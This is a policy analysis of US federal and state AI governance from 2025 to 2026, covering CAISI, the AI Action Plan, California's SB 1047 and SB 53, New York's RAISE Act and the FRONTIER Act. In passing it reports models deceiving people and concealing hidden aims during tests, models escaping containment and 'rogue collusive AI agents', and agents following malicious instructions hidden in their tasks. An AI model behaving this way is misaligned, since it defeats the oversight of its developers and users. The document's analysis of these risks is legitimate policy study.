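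Vance did describe dangers. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that the United States would stop them from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He compared AI to a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his concession that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

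Vance's suspicion of large firms had some basis. The heads of the leading laboratories had asked for regulation in 2023, and even Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing might entrench those firms. But it was a poor argument against the order Trump had just revoked, because almost none of the "startups and grad students" Vance wanted to protect could have afforded a training run that reached the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

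Every danger in the speech comes from human actors, whether censors, regulators or foreign governments. In Deborah Stone's terms, the causes are intentional. The comparison with a sword fits this view, since a sword does nothing until someone picks it up. The comparison does not cover a system that acts against its owners' wishes, a possibility the speech did not discuss.

### The institute's new name

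On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had written guidance and tested models that companies chose to show it, but it had never been able to limit anyone.

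Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the adversaries' models. It would resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

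Lutnick's list keeps the weapons and cyberattacks named in Biden's order but omits the order's other example, evading human control by deception. The words "such as" made the list illustrative, and researchers had already shown models deceiving people in laboratory experiments. Officials could therefore have treated deception as a demonstrable risk, although the announcement did not require them to.

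Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, thought Commerce had kept its commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, Carvao described the change as a pivot from a vision of governance built on long-term risk and public accountability to one that put speed and global competition first.

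The institute's later work supports MacKenzie's account of the testing itself. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that might have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. A staff paper for the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as the restructured and renamed AI Safety Institute, and as the body that tests the most advanced American and foreign models.

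In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 were still in effect. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but doesn't specify which terms changed. The number of companies with agreements, all of which had joined voluntarily, had risen from two to five under an administration that had promised to stop focusing on safety.

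Carvao has the better case on the purpose of the testing. In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Ordinary security tests found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims that favoured the Chinese Communist Party. This was not among the institute's subjects under Biden, and it has more to do with competition between states than with accidents or weapons.

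Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take a narrower version of Carvao's view in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They count the British and American renamings among several signs, each with its own cause, that governments no longer presented checking for catastrophic risk as the main purpose of this work, though they acknowledge that testing before release had grown over the same period. Their main argument is that such tests can show that a model is able to do something harmful, such as write working malware, but can't show that it lacks a hidden aim, because a model that concealed one during the test would produce the same record as a model without one. An institute told to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks will therefore find misuse much easier to study than loss of control, even if no one has told it to ignore the latter.

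### What the AI Action Plan recommends

The White House set out the new policy mainly in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July. Most of the plan concerns exports, government use of AI and faster building permits. It criticises Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Yet its introduction, signed by David Sacks among others, calls for preventing theft and misuse of advanced technology and for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". That wording is broader than Lutnick's "demonstrable" risks, and close to the worry in "Frontier AI Regulation" that developers can't predict what their models will be able to do.

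The section on frontier models accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for these risks. It also gives a reason for testing that Biden's order had not stressed: because American companies lead, the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Anderljung and colleagues had also expected rivals to catch up, but concluded that governments should restrain the first developer.

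The Plan goes further than Biden's policy on biosecurity. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and a criminal could try to order pieces of a dangerous virus. Biden's order led to a scheme that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened their orders, and suppliers attested that they did so. The Plan recommends the same condition on federal money, but calls for customer identity checks and for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommends that suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

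The Plan's passage on interpretability and control is closer to the concerns of safety researchers than anything in Vance's speech. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that even experts often can't explain a particular output. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, start a programme on interpretability, AI control systems and resistance to attack. The harm it describes is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Safety researchers start from the same lack of understanding, but they would add that a poorly understood system might escape control.

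The Plan reversed federal policy on bias. It directs the government's standards body to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. It also recommends that agencies buy only from "frontier large language model developers" whose systems are objective, and an executive order made this a requirement the same day. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises the order as requiring accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Officials thus kept the existing category of frontier developers but applied it to a new harm, ideological bias. Deepfakes remained a federal concern, both as sexual images made without consent and as false evidence in court.

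People who favour safeguards were fairly pleased with the Plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) listed the section on frontier models first among the Plan's promising parts. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted six areas in which the Plan would increase oversight. Bullock also warned that the Plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the Plan as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The Plan asks agencies to test frontier models, but it does not require any developer to submit one for testing.

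### Framing by framing

The table compares Biden's order and the institute's early work with federal policy up to May 2026, shortly before Trump's executive order on frontier models.

| Framing | Word | Object | Harm | Remedy | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Kept | Kept, with no definition or threshold | Weapons and cyberattacks kept; political slant added | Voluntary testing kept | White House, Action Plan |
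| Compute reporting | Dropped | 10^26 FLOP boundary dropped | Survived under other headings | Dropped | White House, order of 20 January 2025 |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Kept | Kept | Kept | Testing kept; stricter DNA screening recommended | U.S. Department of Commerce; Action Plan |
| Cyber offence | Kept | Kept, with more attention to foreign models | Kept | Testing kept | U.S. Department of Commerce |
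| Loss of control | Dropped, though "control" survived as a research topic | Kept, as poorly understood frontier systems | Changed to unreliability in high-stakes use | Research only | White House, Action Plan |
| Extinction | Never in Biden's order | None | None | None | Absent from both orders and the Action Plan |
| Bias and disinformation | "Bias" kept in a new sense; "misinformation" struck out | Models that agencies buy; Chinese models | Changed from discrimination to political slant and censorship | Rules for federal purchases | Akin; Action Plan |

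The table includes extinction because so much public argument in 2023 was about it, but Biden's order never mentioned it, so Trump had nothing to remove. The order did mention loss of control, in a single clause about deception, and this is the only concern distinctive of safety researchers that Trump removed from federal policy.

The reversal removed work on disinformation as well as the label. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had stressed watermarks that would distinguish synthetic content from real. The new list of tasks does not include watermarking or anything similar.

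### Why these parts survived

Relevance to national security explains most of the column on harms. Defence and intelligence agencies already deal with weapons and cyberattacks, whichever party is in power, but not with discrimination. It does not explain why Trump dropped the compute reporting requirement. A security agency would presumably like to know who is training the largest models, and Biden had based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry in the nation's defence.

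Association with Biden explains that decision better. Trump revoked the AI order along with dozens of unrelated ones, without stating any objection to its contents, and the press release on the diffusion rule mentions Biden's administration in the headline and three more times in the text. But the institute, the company agreements and DNA screening also dated from Biden's presidency, and the new administration continued all of them in some form.

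DNA screening is an especially useful comparison with compute reporting because both came from the same revoked order, served national security and were more than voluntary. Yet the administration abolished the reporting duty and proposed to tighten the screening. One obvious difference is that the burden of screening falls on laboratories and DNA suppliers, while the burden of compute reporting fell on AI developers. The rest of the table fits this pattern, since federal policy kept no general duty on developers and attached conditions only to those that wanted to sell to the government.

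Existing offices and contracts also influenced what survived. CAISI had staff who could run tests and companies that had agreed to take part, so the Plan could assign it work in section after section. Commerce had never finished its reporting rule, so dropping it disrupted no established routine. But continuity can't explain the additions, such as the agreements with three more companies. The leadership also changed. Kelly left within weeks of the inauguration, and Axios reports that the administration pushed out a later director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, after only four days.

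Rivalry with China clearly shaped the treatment of exports. On the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department also warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. The rivalry explains the treatment of frontier models less well, because Vance cited competition as a reason for fewer rules and, five months later, the Action Plan cited it as a reason for more testing.

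The best explanation, though tentative with so few cases, is that security concerns largely determined which harms stayed, the cost to American AI companies determined the remedies, and dislike of Biden determined which names and documents were removed. This suggests that the definition survived where officials could restate it as a security matter and act on it without compelling developers to do anything.

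### The attempts to stop state laws

Without federal duties on developers, state laws mattered more, and the administration's allies tried to block those too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) presented this moratorium and the revocation of the order as parts of one effort to clear the way for unregulated innovation.

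The House text exempted general laws that treated AI like anything else, but not laws on catastrophic risk. A state could still have applied its ordinary fraud law to a chatbot, but could not have enforced a safety law written for frontier models. When the moratorium ran into trouble in the Senate, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version that would have spared some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The exemptions show which harms senators thought they had to accommodate, and these did not include mass-casualty risks.

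The Action Plan took a milder approach three weeks later, recommending that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws". It did not specify whether a law against catastrophic risks would count as prudent.

In December 2025, after supporters failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but again not those on catastrophic risk.

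The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A draft leaked in November had also attacked California's SB 53 and dismissed the catastrophic risks it addresses as speculative, but Trump signed a text without that passage. The signed order still left laws like SB 53 open to challenge, because it told officials to look for state rules that force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, and SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute, which takes Congress or a court, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

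## Catastrophic risk in state laws and in the federal bills that followed

The state laws that the administration wanted to challenge grew out of a failed California bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and often help write it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the political arms of the Center for AI Safety and the Economic Security Project, and the youth group Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

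The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, drew on concepts from President Biden's executive order. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies described risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. The bill covered only the severe end of that range, and its definition of harm didn't mention extinction.

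### SB 1047 and its critical harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed four "critical harms" that a model might cause or materially enable:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
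- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the fourth item would have left courts to decide what was comparable. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

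Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that an outsider could check. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to ordinary use inside the company. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

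The attorney general could sue over a breach. If the breach caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later breaches. A newly trained model fell under the bill only if it cost over $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first breach involving such a model was over $10 million. A court could compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

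The state senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. The final vote, in late August, was 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that it would hurt academics and small developers.

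Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to what the bill chose to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he accepted catastrophic harm as a reason to legislate, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In Herweg and colleagues' terms, the decision window had closed but the subject stayed on the agenda. Newsom helped keep it there by asking three experts, including Li, for advice.

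### What the experts advised

Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Its advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025 and set out eight principles without arguing for or against any bill. Markus Anderljung, Bengio and Miles Brundage reviewed the draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype. The group took frontier models as its subject from the start and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

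Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to consider evidence beyond harms already observed, including modelling, simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other industries, such as energy and consumer products. This mattered to SB 1047's supporters because nobody could point to a mass-casualty event caused by AI. The authors acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely such events are. They also argued that early choices in a technology's design are hard to reverse, and in a section heading they recommended "acting on open policy windows", which is Kingdon's term.

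They mainly proposed transparency, because AI companies disclosed little about their data, safety practices and testing. They recommended disclosure rules backed by whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, an approach they called "trust but verify".

Newsom's experts partly agreed with him about thresholds. They said thresholds were often imperfect but necessary, and advised legislators to choose one that served a stated goal and to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. The usual American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude one of their own examples of a frontier model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the company built on a model trained with about a thirtieth of that compute.

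### What SB 53 kept

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he amended it to incorporate the experts' findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". The term covers any foreseeable and material risk that, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, a developer will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

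- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. A model that might escape but could not plausibly hurt many people or do a billion dollars of damage poses no catastrophic risk under the statute. The definition also excludes information available from other sources, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

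| Part of the definition | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Models above a compute threshold and a training cost | Models above the same compute threshold; strictest duties only for companies with high revenue | Mostly kept |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage; other harms as grave | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Kept and made more precise; open category dropped |
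| Cause | Developers who fail to take reasonable care | The same, with more emphasis on what companies do not disclose | Kept and extended |
| Remedy | Release ban, shutdown capability, audits, heavy penalties | Published frameworks, incident reports, smaller penalties | Weakened |

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, the law he signed. SB 53 too covers only very large models, and the legislature concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and might then need another law. His stated reason for the veto therefore can't explain why he accepted the second bill. The two bills differ most in the remedy, which is also what companies had fought hardest. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

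SB 53 changed which harms count as catastrophic. SB 1047 covered a human hacker who used a model's precise instructions to attack a power grid. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful oversight, unless the attack fits one of the other two items. SB 53 also lists evading control as a danger in its own right, whereas SB 1047 mentioned a model's escape only as a type of incident to report. Loss of control, which federal officials had dropped from their list of risks that June, thus became more prominent in California law.

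SB 53's findings also echo the International AI Safety Report in referring to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the report's three groups of risks. The findings leave out the third group, systemic risks, much as the governor's experts had set aside effects on jobs.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The company sets its own thresholds for danger. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. SB 1047 did not require this. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test.

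SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its checks on cloud customers. It kept whistleblower protection, but its new protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have covered all employees and many contractors.

In mid-2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, citing the experts' advice, added a requirement for annual outside audits but delayed it until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. This provision was dropped late in the process, and the final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. According to the committee's analysis that September, TechNet and other industry groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

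### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a rival to California's SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025, before California had finished its bill. It used SB 1047's term, "critical harm", and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a mass-casualty weapon or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The Act did not list evading control separately. The Future of Privacy Forum considered the Act's causation test narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

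The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 in its restrictions and penalties. It banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same maximum fines for a $100 million training run.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendments replaced New York's definition of harm with California's, including the 50-person threshold and the item on evading control. They also removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's, and gave oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

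Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 with the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same basic duties, but added an audit requirement. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Newsom had vetoed an audit requirement in California in 2024, and legislators there had removed one in 2025. The Illinois audits start two years earlier than the date California had considered.

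### Why the states copied each other

Companies wanted the states' rules to match, because a developer that sells the same model everywhere would rather write one safety framework than several. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to harmonise California's rules with federal and European ones. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it but also asked for a national law. Bommasani and colleagues had also called harmonisation critical to reducing the burden on developers. Hochul's office presented the New York law as part of a "unified benchmark" with California.

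The same advocates also worked in more than one state. Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, went on to sponsor SB 53 and campaign for the RAISE Act. In September 2026 all three of SB 1047's original sponsors signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), asking for a federal law. People who had already defended a definition in one legislature had little reason to write another for the next. Baumgartner and Jones described this kind of venue shopping, but these advocates kept using the old venues as they added new ones.

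Fear of federal pre-emption probably mattered too, though the evidence is circumstantial. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. The usual argument for pre-emption, that companies can't comply with 50 different rules, is weaker if the leading states have the same one. California's legislators expected Congress to act. AGORA's text of SB 53 directs the state to align its definitions with any federal ones that suit the law's purposes, and lets developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Although California resisted federal pre-emption, SB 53 also bars the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk.

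### From the states to Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page text would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer groups objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's pre-emption was narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate had rejected in 2025.

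Obernolte then put the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. He introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same figures, three kinds of conduct and exclusions.

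The bill's few changes are significant. It adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, which restores some of the human-directed cyberattacks that SB 53 left out. It also treats any loss of control as a critical safety incident. In California, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although separate clauses cover realised catastrophic risks and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might therefore go unreported in California but would be reportable under the federal bill.

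The FRONTIER Act also proposed a new remedy, under which the Department of Commerce would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. This resembles the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The assessors would look for an "acceptable" level of risk, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the size and probability of each. SB 1047's standard had been whether a risk was unreasonable. On a simple reading of the federal test, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage equals an expected loss of $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $2 billion in benefits would pass. Someone who thinks no company should take such a chance with other people's lives would reject the test even if the estimates were accurate.

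The breakout of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems that July gave supporters of regulation a focusing event. By 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language to the FRONTIER Act on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside the environment its developer has set, and was asking for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill as introduced would have required companies to report an escape and describe how they manage such risks, while Subramanyam's proposal aimed more directly at preventing escapes.

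Pressure on Congress grew in September. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The letter published by ARI asked the government to set binding standards and Congress to leave stronger state laws alone. But as of 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

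Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Problem it names | Main remedy | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Catastrophic risk; conflicting state rules | Audits twice a year; three-year freeze on state laws | Draft of 4 June; frontier provisions moved to H.R. 9925 |
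| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Catastrophic risk; conflicting state rules | Safety frameworks, audits, licensed assessors | Introduced 23 July; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous frontier models | Independent assessment; power to block models | Put forward by Trahan without Obernolte; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Loss of control over AI agents | Approval before release | New that week, from Schiff; not law |
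| SAFE AI Act | Companies that write their own rules; models that escape and hack | Government standards and evaluators inside companies; liability | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act differs most from the state laws. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Her complaint challenges the premise of SB 53 that secrecy was a large part of the problem and disclosure would help. The draft would let government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest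 of the three but warn that most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

### The price of agreement

Critics can argue that the states reached a common definition by giving up most of what it was meant to achieve. California dropped the release ban, and New York then dropped its own and cut its maximum fine by 90% to match California. Legislators who copy an existing law also copy the compromise behind it. In October, Hashim made a related argument against Anthropic's draft federal bill, warning that a weak law could close the policy window and prevent a stronger one.

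The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a law that holds companies to their published promises is worthwhile even if the promises are modest, and the reports it produces will help legislators write better rules. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the organisation whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, likewise argued that governments need companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks.

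So far the weaker laws have not prevented stronger ones. Illinois added audits to California's text within a year, and the federal bills of late 2026 go well beyond California's law. The incidents of summer 2026 probably did more to bring about these stronger measures than the disclosures under the weaker laws did. As far as the public record shows, nobody learned of those incidents through California's reporting system, and the state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027. On 7 December, Californian legislators introduced a package that includes safety standards, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down from the start.

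## The 2026 federal definition of a frontier model by cyber capability

On 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It created the category of "covered frontier model" and based it only on how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Trump had begun his term by revoking Biden's attempt to identify dangerous models, and his officials had since argued that rules for AI developers would slow the country down.

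### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. More than 40 partners received it for "defensive security work" under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for security, but *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't intend. An attacker who finds one before a defender repairs it can use it to steal data or shut down a hospital.

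On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury. They wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

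In Kingdon's terms this was a focusing event, though an unusual one, because officials were reacting to a company's account of what its own model could do rather than to an actual bank failure or network outage.

In May, the week that more companies agreed to let CAISI test their models, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed giving the government a short period to "kick the tires" of new models. Companies would show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, summarised the idea with approval.

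### The signing that Trump called off

The White House planned a ceremony for 21 May and invited the leaders of five AI companies. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

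Accounts of what changed his mind differ in detail. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning and warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a *Politico* report that Sacks spoke to Trump the night before, and other reports that the companies' chief executives could not attend. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Bessent, however, reportedly wanted the order signed, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged the president to make testing mandatory.

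Twelve days later Trump signed almost the same text. The leaked draft would have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners, and the final order cut this to 30 days. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The other changes to the section on frontier models are trivial, and the clause ruling out a licence requirement was already in the draft.

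The shorter, 30-day period addressed the complaint about delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months, so a developer that waited 90 days could lose much of its lead. But a 30-day voluntary review can become compulsory as easily as a 90-day one. Sacks dropped his opposition anyway, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

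### What section 3 provides

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending the government's own networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test and a procedure.

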